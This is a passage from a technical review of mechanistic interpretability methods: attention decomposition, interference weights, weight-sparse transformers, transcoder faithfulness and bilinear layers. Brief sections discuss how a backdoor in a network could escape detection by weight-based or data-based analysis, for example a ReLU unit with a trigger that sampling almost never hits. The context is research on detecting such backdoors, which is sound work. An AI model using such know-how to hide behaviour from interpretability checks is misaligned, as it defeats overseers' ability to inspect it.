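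*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), from the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, goes further by replacing an attention layer with thousands of small heads, of which only a few are active at once. Each head writes along a single direction, so it resembles a feature. Heads in the same group share query and key weights. Performance was clearly worse when the small heads had fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads, which suggests that matching a query to a key usually takes several dimensions. The "Mary Sue" example also suggests this.

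In February 2026 the group announced complete replacement models through *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's software package. These combine the small heads with transcoders, so both attention and MLP layers consist of sparse parts. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can now generate such attribution graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B on the website Neuronpedia. For each attention node, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the query and key features that contributed most, singly and in pairs.

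This includes attention in the graph from the start, without a separate search for head loadings. However, the small heads' query and key weights are trained rather than copied from the model. The pairs therefore explain why the replacement attends to a position, while the original may attend there for another reason. Kamath and colleagues also rely on trained features, but they connect them with the model's own matrix.

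Another approach changes the model so that it has less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that each head attends to few tokens, and compared ten attribution graphs from this model with ten from the ordinary one. In the sparse model, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of the attention behind the edges. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), such training leaves performance close to the original. But the graphs describe the altered model, so the method suits developers who are willing to use that model instead.

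Many newer tools still hold attention patterns fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does so for Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes both images and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. Draye and colleagues also hold the patterns fixed in their software, and they call explaining attention an important next step.

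## Whether large weights mark interactions the model uses

Unlike an attribution graph, which includes only features that were active on one prompt, a table of weights includes every pair of features. Some of its largest entries connect features that are never active together in real text. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Pearce and colleagues consider reading weights viable even for large language models, while Olah and colleagues suspect that these spurious entries are the fundamental obstacle to explaining a whole model.

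### How unrelated features become connected

A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. In the small networks studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), rarely active features could share dimensions, and the less often features were active, the more of them a network represented.

Suppose a network has to pass five features through a stream with only two dimensions. Each feature should activate only its own copy on the other side, so the ideal table of virtual weights has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. Suppose they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network reads and writes each feature along the same direction. The virtual weight between two features is then the cosine of the angle between their directions.

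| Connection | Angle | Ideal weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature to its own copy | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| A feature to the copies of its two neighbours | 72° | 0 | 0.31 |
| A feature to the other two copies | 144° | 0 | −0.81 |

If feature 1 responds to Arabic script and its neighbour, feature 2, to Python code, the two may never occur together. The weight from feature 1 to the copy of feature 2 is still 0.31. This does little harm if each copy subtracts 0.31 and then applies a ReLU. When only feature 1 is active, its own copy gets 0.69 and the others get zero, so there is little pressure during training to remove the connection. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, each adds 0.31 to the copy of feature 2, which then passes the threshold although feature 2 is absent.

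More dimensions make the overlaps smaller but don't remove them. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the average squared overlap between different directions is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). With 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.06 across millions of pairs.

Even a perfect feature dictionary wouldn't solve the problem, because the features would still share a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes how every overlapping feature adds to a virtual weight in proportion to its overlap. The weight therefore combines the intended connection and the interference in a single number.

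Overlap can also be useful. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a network can arrange correlated features so that interference strengthens the signal. For example, if "rain" often occurs with "umbrella", a positive weight between them may be useful because each word makes the other more likely. Researchers therefore have to check how a weight affects the model to tell whether it is interference.

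### A toy model with known answers

Olah and colleagues studied this question in networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They considered two ways to define interference. The first is to compare each virtual weight with its ideal value in a model without the compression. The second is to remove the weight and measure the change in the model's loss, which is its average prediction error. Removing a real weight increases the loss, while removing an interference weight leaves it unchanged or reduces it.

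They then trained a second network from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

Interference weights can be as large as real ones, so researchers can't always remove them by ignoring small weights. Olah and colleagues built a harder example with this overlap by squeezing a more complex circuit with 128 features through 16 dimensions. They tried to identify the real weights by size, by average effect, and by how often each weight had any effect. The results looked much more promising when they gave important weights more credit than trivial ones. In the same toy setting, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced a method that learns which weights matter most. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the full model, so some of the discarded weights had been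 raising the loss.

Olah and colleagues studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights, but they also ask whether safety researchers could simply ignore these weights. The connections exist in the model, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that researchers can ignore the weights for alignment purposes, but they aren't fully convinced. Their caution seems right, because an attacker can choose inputs that combine features that don't normally occur together in text.

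### Interference in a trained language model

The toy networks had a known right answer, which real models lack. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson looked for interference in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so they could multiply out its matrices exactly. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features plus an error term, then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

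For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of a token with probability p, it is

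½w² E[s²p(1 − p)],

where E is the average over text. This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. Suppose the source is active with s = 1. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores only 0.00045, because other parts of the model have already ruled that token out.

Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed. At one position, the change is

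log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the token is the correct one,

and the logarithm alone if it isn't. For a positive weight from an active source, the logarithm is negative. If the token is never correct after that source, as with "utions" after "IN", removing the weight can only lower the loss, so the weight is harmful.

The researchers estimated effectiveness for every weight from about 537 million tokens. Measuring helpfulness reliably also takes a lot of data, since the same weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Calculating helpfulness takes little compute for the three types of connection that lead directly to the logits but a lot for the other three, so they measured it for random samples and selected examples.

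Helpful and harmful weights turned up at every size.

| Part of the model | Its largest weights | What the measurements showed |
|---|---|---|
| Token "IN" | To "utions" | Harmful |
| A feature for Chinese text | To Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters | Helpful |
| A feature for word endings, especially French | To Arabic-script tokens | Ineffective or harmful |
| A feature active on new lines in code | From positions in the text | Mostly cancelled by attention |

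The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the others near the top were also plausible capital-letter endings.

The new-line feature shows another way a large weight can mislead. Its largest positive inputs come from positions, but position also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect. Together the two act as a nearly constant bias, so the feature depends less on where a token is in the text than those weights suggest. The strong negative weights from spaces and similar tokens matter more, though a search for the largest positive weights would miss them. These tokens raise the amount of attention input the feature needs, so it stays off on them and becomes active on new lines.

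A weight's effectiveness is a better sign than its size of whether it is helpful, but an imperfect one. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones, and only the most effective were consistently helpful. Within each of the six types of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. This makes sense, since training should most strongly correct the harmful weights that affect predictions most.

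### Removing interference still leaves too many weights

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective. The model's loss on held-out text was 3.38 before they removed any.

| Weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing weights by size did much worse. But even the smallest version in the table has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights were kept, which is roughly the size of the original model.

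A better way of choosing weights might not help enough. Nearly half of a random sample of 7,765 weights (47.6%) were helpful on average. But the benefits were concentrated, and Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million weights, and the estimate assumes that the effects of removing many weights add up. They suspect the real problem is the choice of tokens and features as units. If the model first groups tokens by language or part of speech, for example, a short rule about groups could replace thousands of weights between individual tokens.

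This is strong evidence that interference exists in a trained language model. The "utions" example is especially convincing because it involves only tokens, so a faulty feature dictionary can't explain it. The amount of interference in a large model is harder to estimate, because this model had only one layer. Its loss was also still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some harmful weights.

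Both measurements also depend on the text used. A connection that is part of a backdoor has no measured effect if the trigger never appears, so a researcher who filtered by effectiveness would discard it. This is a problem because one of the main reasons to read weights is to find behaviour that doesn't show up in the data.

### Addition, where the weights read well

Weights are much easier to read when researchers keep to a narrow subject. The researchers who developed attribution graphs gave models 10,000 prompts, one for every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their 18-layer research model, they examined the virtual weights between the 2,931 features that were prominent on these sums.

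Most of the connections made sense. Features for the numbers in the question feed "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These feed features for properties of the answer. For example, a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 receives input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The connections in the weights were a more general version of those in the attribution graph for 36 + 59.

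This is good evidence that virtual weights contain real circuits, and that much of the confusion comes from pairs of unrelated features. But the case is unusually favourable, because the researchers could test every possible sum and plot exactly when each feature was active, which can't be done for every possible sentence about medicine or law. Even here, they mislabelled some features when they relied on ordinary text examples. For instance, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one representing any sum ending in 5.

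### Weighting by co-activation

For general text, the same researchers tried to reduce interference by taking into account how often features are active together. If V is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, with activations aᵢ and aⱼ, their adjusted weight is

V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ].

If the two features are never active together, the result is zero, however large V is. They tried this on a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features that seemed unrelated. After the adjustment, many more of the top connections made sense, and a sensible connection to an ultimate frisbee feature remained near the top.

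They also checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in this sample. This suggests interference in a model much larger than the one Turner and colleagues studied, although some of these pairs might be active together in other text.

The adjustment has two serious faults. First, it ranks some extremely small weights highly because their features often occur together, so the ranking may reflect the text more than the model's connections. Second, it misses inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection is working. The effectiveness measure partly avoids this by calculating whether a feature would have become active without the weight.

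### Bilinear layers don't escape the problem

A bilinear layer's table of interactions is exact, but exactness doesn't prevent interference. Suppose a unit multiplies the input's component along a "not" direction by its component along a "bad" direction, and these directions are at right angles. A "past tense" direction overlaps with the first by 0.3 and with the second by 0.2. If the three features have activations n, b and p, the unit computes

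(n + 0.3p)(b + 0.2p) = nb + 0.3pb + 0.2np + 0.06p².

All four coefficients are correct for every input, but only nb is wanted. Even if past tense and "bad" were never active together, their entry in the table would still be 0.3.

Bilinear layers may be more exposed to interference in one respect, because a product has no threshold. Sharkey notes that functions such as ReLU can remove small amounts of interference between overlapping features, as the threshold does in the pentagon example. In the bilinear layer, when "bad" and past tense both have an activation of 1 and "not" is absent, the unit still outputs 0.36, and the layer passes it on. Training might make features overlap less as a result, which would make the table easier to read, but that would need to be measured.

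The results for bilinear language models are only partial evidence on whether large weights mark interactions the model uses. The two-eigenvector approximations by Pearce and colleagues suggest that the largest components matter on real text, and the strongest pairs in their negation circuit made sense. But neither result shows whether any particular pair improves the model's predictions. Researchers could test this by removing one pair's coefficient at a time and measuring the loss.

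The closest evidence comes from attention in the tiny transformer. About 105 million of its virtual weights are query-key weights, which multiply a token or position on one side by a token or position on the other. Turner and colleagues found the same general relationship between size, effectiveness and helpfulness in these weights as in the rest of the model. Softmax makes attention harder to compare with a bilinear MLP layer, but a table of exact products can clearly contain interference.

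### Training with very few weights

Another remedy is to prevent interference during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a very straightforward way to ensure that no interference weights remain.

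The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it, replacing everything else with its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

One circuit selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a string. A neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies its type, and an attention head finds the mark and copies the type to the end. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them. Because there are so few connections, a researcher might be able to find the circuit from the weights without knowing the task.

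Another circuit counts nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model miscount, and that a very long list would dilute the signal. Both predictions were correct, which is much better evidence than a simple diagram. But this circuit's components have 283 connections, plus another 1,217 for parts left out of the simplified account, and they doubt that anyone could easily trace it without data from the task.

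*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports a serious fault in the search for circuits. Drori gave the search a nonsense task in which the model had to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the original model had no reason to learn this rule. In other cases, parts changed roles once the search had removed the rest of the model.

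Drori also ran the search 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, while the original model was right 81% of the time. He blames the search rather than sparse training. He set the removed parts to zero, which is harsher than the method Gao and colleagues used, and he acknowledges that using averages instead might have given more faithful circuits.

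Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one MLP weight at a time, without searching for circuits, and asked a language model to write a rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The table shows how many nonzero weights had rules that passed reliably on new text.

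| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still had no short description that passed. Removing unnecessary connections therefore isn't enough to make the rest easy to understand.

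The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. They have tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one by training maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed the ordinary model's prediction as expected. These results are preliminary and cover two simple tasks.

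An option that takes less compute is to make the replacement sparse and leave the model unchanged. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes training transcoders in which each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Its preliminary results are moderately encouraging.

### Bounding interactions with proofs

The remaining proposal is to measure how much error a researcher would make by ignoring interactions, rather than to label weights as real or spurious. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this with compact proofs, which guarantee a model's performance with less computation than running it on every input. A better explanation allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

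The features come from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features. At each MLP neuron, the researchers keep the feature with the largest contribution and treat the others as a source of error. The interaction score for another feature j at neuron k is proportional to

‖oₖ‖ × |uⱼ(wₖ·dⱼ)|,

where uⱼ is the feature's activation, dⱼ is its direction, and wₖ and oₖ are the neuron's input and output weights. Large weights therefore count only when the feature is active. The score is deliberately cautious. Even two features that simply add at a neuron, and so don't interact in the strict sense, receive a positive score.

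In a 33-million-parameter model trained on short stories, the largest feature supplied an average of 30% of a neuron's total input. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The researchers then kept only the largest feature for each token at each neuron in the middle layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

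The penalty changes the crosscoder, not the model. It favours a description with fewer interactions, which may or may not match how the model computes. Stronger penalties made the full reconstruction worse, and at one setting it kept only half of its original fidelity in that layer. The method gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but the errors grow too large to guarantee anything useful about the whole model.

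## Whether an explanation of one input holds for others

Pearce and colleagues favour reading weights partly because an explanation drawn from a dataset may fail on inputs unlike those in it. Attribution graphs are the extreme case, since each one describes a single prompt. A graph can be right about its prompt without showing which other prompts the model processes the same way.

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from researchers who use attributions themselves. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing what an attention head does across a large body of text. The researchers used it on heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including two that Anthropic had already studied on narrow tasks, and found that what a head does on general text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

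Sometimes an explanation extends easily to other inputs. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The QK attribution pairs a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head copies a token. The account of induction heads from small models still applies, except that this head matches sounds instead of tokens.

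### Three jobs in one head

Anthropic first studied the line-width head, which is in an early layer, because it helps the model track line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, the head also does two unrelated things. When the tokeniser splits a long word such as "interpretability", the head attends from "ability" back to "interpret". The tokeniser also splits the years 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1".

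Principal component analysis separated the head's queries, keys and outputs into clusters that matched the three behaviours. Luger and colleagues treat these clusters only as a source of guesses, because the directions in which activations vary most needn't affect attention. A stronger test, which they leave for later, would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that the three together reproduce the original.

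*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites an earlier example of such a head, which Janiak and colleagues described in 2023. The head is in a four-layer transformer, and its function changes with the context. Removing a head like this disrupts several functions at once, so removing it shows that the head matters but not what it does.

An attention head can have several jobs more easily than a neuron can. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head can write information about years in one direction and about split words in another, and later layers can tell the two apart using this head's output alone. A label for the whole head is therefore unlikely to hold for new text, but an explanation in terms of features might if each job uses its own features.

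It is easy to generalise too far from individual inputs. On individual years, the attributions paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the three digits that followed. Together with the attention patterns, this suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues changed only the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

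The rule was wrong for 13 years out of 1,000, but those years must appear often in the text a language model processes. Each attribution had split its own score correctly, and the mistake came from assuming that untested years would behave the same way. Luger and colleagues don't explain why the behaviour stops at 1986.

### One job with many feature pairs

On multiple-choice questions, the answer-selection head matches a query feature for being about to give an answer with a key feature for "correct answer", then copies the label of that option. But none of the texts on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions, and it used entirely different features when classifying the sentiment of a text or following a dialogue between two speakers.

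These cases still have the same form. The key feature marks some content as relevant, the query feature indicates that the model is about to produce content of that kind, and the head copies it. Someone who compared only the features in separate attribution graphs might count this one mechanism as several.

Luger and colleagues used the head's weights to look for a common mechanism. They multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the key matrix and searched for other features that the matrix maps to nearly the same place. The closest ones also marked some kind of relevant content. These features were almost at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, so their closeness comes from the head's weights. They found a similar result on the query side. For the line-width head, by contrast, the features with the highest virtual weights to a year feature were all about years.

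Unlike single-prompt graphs, the weights allow comparisons between features that never occur together. They also complicate the idea of interference. If features cluster on both the query and key sides, the head's table probably gives a high score to the multiple-choice query feature paired with the sentiment key feature. A filter based on effects in real text would discard this entry because the two features are never active together, even though the entry would be a sign of the head's general rule.

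Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single job, but they aren't fully convinced because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test against the rest. The job may also be hard to describe because it needs many dimensions. They suspect that many attention mechanisms can't be broken down into matches between one query direction and one key direction. Mechanisms with two to six dimensions should be manageable to interpret, but some may use almost all of a head's dimensions, and researchers have little experience interpreting those.

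### The odd one out

Luger and colleagues relied mainly on sentences they wrote themselves to discover what a third head does. The head attends between places and people, but the pattern made little sense on ordinary text. So they wrote 185 sentences that each named five cities and said all five were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other, compared with 20% expected by chance.

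The paper calls this same-set suppression, and it is visible in the queries and keys that the head's weights produce. After the average was subtracted from the query vectors for countries and the key vectors for cities, a country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities were positively related, at 0.17, so the head reverses the relationship.

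This rule worked very well on the test sentences, but on real text the head was still hard to understand. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others named places from a single region with no odd one out. In one text, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "a real laugh".

An attribution for this one score explained the high attention to "a". The largest contribution came from a query feature for Ivory Coast and a key feature for Zambia. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with each of the 51 other African countries, attention mostly stayed well above 0.08, with a median of 0.27.

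A table of weights could contain the entry for Ivory Coast and Zambia, but it couldn't show that a Zambian feature would be active on the word "a", because that depended on the text and on another attention head.

### Explanations that carry over

Other studies have tested directly whether a mechanism found on some prompts works on others. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines a circuit, the parts of a model that make a verb agree with its subject. Activations taken from one sentence template generally controlled agreement in another about as well as activations from the same template. The circuit also worked with 36 pairs of verb forms that hadn't been used to study it. However, testing in both directions showed that activations from the SIMPLE template worked less well in the other templates, even though activations from those templates worked in SIMPLE.

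*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment across 100 prompts per concept. The graphs shared a common core but differed outside it. The features that best predicted a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is encouraging, though a random feature is a low baseline because most features are rarely active.

Researchers can also check a graph against variations of its prompt. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a language model writes four or five new prompts with the same structure but different content. These prompts should expose labels that are much too narrow, but are unlikely to reveal rare exceptions. For example, a test of five random years between 1000 and 1999 would miss all 13 exceptions to the year rule about 94% of the time.

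### When the replacement works differently

Attribution graphs have a further weakness if they use transcoders, because a transcoder can match a layer's outputs on familiar inputs through a different mechanism. Its outputs may then differ from the layer's on new inputs.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each number in its input. The layer needs two ReLU units per number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and transcoders normally learn these same units. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 in all the others. The transcoder learned a special feature that recognised this repeated example and produced the whole output for it. The ordinary features for the first three positions changed so that they stayed off for that example.

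The layer has no such special unit. The transcoder learned one because training rewards it for using few features, and the unit let it represent the repeated example with one active feature instead of three. More repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty both made this more likely.

An example with made-up weights shows how such a transcoder could fail. Suppose the special feature has activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that activation to each of the first three outputs. The ordinary feature for x₁ has activation ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the features for x₂ and x₃ follow the same pattern.

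| First three inputs | Original layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |

If the third kind of input is rare in the training data, the error hardly affects the transcoder's average score.

The difference also shows up when we slightly change the repeated example. Raising x₁ a little raises only the first output of the original layer, but it raises all three outputs of the transcoder. The table of these responses is the layer's Jacobian. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match the Jacobian, the special feature disappeared, though some of the ordinary features remained slightly wrong. He doesn't think a transcoder for a real model should match the Jacobian perfectly, because features that share neurons create many small responses that an explanation should leave out. He also describes the note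 as very preliminary.

An ordinary transcoder has to match the model again after every layer, which limits how far it can diverge from the model's computation. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that cross-layer transcoders can replace a chain of steps with several direct connections. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. Preliminary evidence points to similar problems in real language models, where the two types of transcoder sometimes led to very different explanations of the same behaviour. The missing steps between Copenhagen and Denmark may therefore be an example of a more general problem.

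The problem is harder to measure in real models because nobody knows the right answer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used Jacobians and repeated training runs as indirect tests. Features that closely matched a single neuron agreed fairly well with the original layer's Jacobian and tended to reappear in another run. The other features did worse on both tests. Features with a strong match in another run accounted for about 30% of activations in transcoders with 32,000 features, but 14% in those with a million. Many of the remaining features represented recognisable concepts, so the tests cast doubt on their role in the computation more than on their labels.

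Transcoders can still recover real structure. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested them on a model with built-in sparse features, so the correct features were known. Transcoders did better than SAEs on every measure in every configuration, but this shows only how the two methods compare with each other.

### What weights can say about unseen inputs

Reading weights doesn't depend on particular prompts. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues take this furthest by averaging over all possible Gaussian inputs. Their tensor similarity score detected a backdoor without using any images that contained the trigger, but it works only because their networks are polynomials.

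For a polynomial, the average over Gaussian inputs can be calculated by adding and multiplying weights and fixed values such as E[x²] = 1 and E[x⁴] = 3. Two different polynomials differ on almost every input, so a backdoor that changes a polynomial network's output when the trigger is present also changes it on almost every other input, although those changes may be too small to affect any answers.

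A backdoor can be better hidden in a network with ReLUs. Suppose the backdoor adds a unit that computes ReLU(t·x − 6), where t is a trigger direction of length 1. This unit is active on about one Gaussian input in a billion, so random sampling would almost certainly miss it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that today's standard networks don't seem to allow a measure that is independent of data, unaffected by rearranging the weights, and practical to compute. The backdoor result therefore doesn't show that this method could find a backdoor in an ordinary language model. The classifier in the experiment also had only one bilinear layer. Even in polynomial models, the score can respond to weights that make no difference to real inputs, as the earlier test with four numbers showed.

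In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested predictions from weights more directly. To describe a transcoder feature, they looked for tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to it. Many of these connections agreed with attribution graphs, but some didn't hold in every context. The researchers therefore ran the model on each candidate token and kept only the tokens that activated the feature.

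For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, the weight-based descriptions were at least as good as those from existing methods. For features that depend on context, the researchers warn that weights alone can mislead, so they also trace activations on real text. It seems sensible to use weights for the first kind of feature and activation tracing for the second, but this means that weights are least reliable for many of the features that most need explaining.

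### A direct comparison

Both approaches have produced successful predictions. Induction heads behaved on random tokens as predicted from their weights, and same-set suppression held on 98% of new sentences. But nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same model, with both sets of predictions written down before anyone saw the new inputs.

In the closest comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of their small language model into pieces and also trained transcoders for it. They replaced all four MLP layers using each method, and gave each replacement either the original model's activations or activations containing errors from earlier replacements. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when they received those activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations with errors. The weight pieces raised it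 by about 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases.

The transcoders had apparently adapted to their training conditions. But they were trained to match the model's final predictions, whereas Ameisen and colleagues trained theirs to match the output of each MLP layer, so theirs may be less fragile. The test also measured how well each replacement reproduced the model, not how well a person could use it to make predictions.

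Bushnaq and colleagues also offer a reason why explanations of separate inputs might combine. A decomposition with a different component for every training example could reproduce every output perfectly, but it would be a lookup table and would fail on new text. They try to rule this out by requiring that the model still work when any combination of unneeded components is switched back on. The components that explain two inputs could then be put together without spoiling either explanation. Their decomposition only partly meets this requirement, and they don't yet know whether that is enough.

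One practical test was to change a single component by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". Across the whole dataset, the edit had fewer side effects than a small add-on trained on 10 examples, but more than one trained on 947. The case was cherry-picked, but it is the right kind of test, because a good explanation should let someone predict the effects of a change.

A fuller comparison could use a small bilinear language model, since researchers can both read its exact feature interactions from the weights and draw attribution graphs for it. One team would receive the weights, and another would receive graphs for perhaps 50 prompts. Both would use the same feature dictionary, so that differences between dictionaries couldn't affect the result. They would predict where each head attends on new text and how the output changes when someone suppresses a feature. A third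 team would make the same predictions from only the 50 prompts and the model's answers, to test whether either kind of explanation helps.

The new inputs should include ordinary text, unusual combinations of features, and a hidden trigger. If the case for reading weights is right, the first team should do better on the unusual combinations and the trigger. The second team might do better on ordinary text, since its graphs show which features tend to occur together. If it did as well as the first team on the unusual inputs, the main argument for reading weights would be much weaker.

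A pilot on the year rule would take little work. Before running the sweep, a researcher could use the line-width head's weights to calculate how strongly "1" matches each of the 1,000 possible endings. The calculation would have to account for earlier layers and competition from other tokens. If it predicted the drop after 1986, the researcher would have used the weights to find a boundary that the attributions missed.

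## Whether bilinear models perform as well as standard ones

Few developers would use a bilinear model that performed much worse than an ordinary one, however easy its weights were to read. The gap depends on which parts are bilinear. Most experiments make only the MLP layers bilinear and keep softmax attention, which seems to reduce performance only slightly. Bilinear attention reduces performance more, but there is much less evidence about it.

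### Shazeer's comparison of gated layers

In 2016, Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit (GLU), which multiplies two linear maps of its input after passing one of them through a sigmoid, a function whose output lies between 0 and 1. They also suggested leaving out the sigmoid, which gives a bilinear layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared both with versions that replace the sigmoid with ReLU (ReGLU), GELU (GEGLU), or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU (SwiGLU).

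Shazeer trained transformers to fill gaps in web text. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of the standard two, so he reduced its hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to match the parameters and computation of a standard layer. The table gives the log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on held-out text.

| MLP layer | After 65,536 steps | After 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 |
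| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| GLU | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer beat all three ungated layers and the original GLU. After full training, it was 0.029 better than ReLU and 0.012 worse than SwiGLU, so multiplication alone accounted for about 70% of SwiGLU's advantage over ReLU. Shazeer trained each model only once for the full length, but he repeated the shorter runs four times and found a similar proportion.

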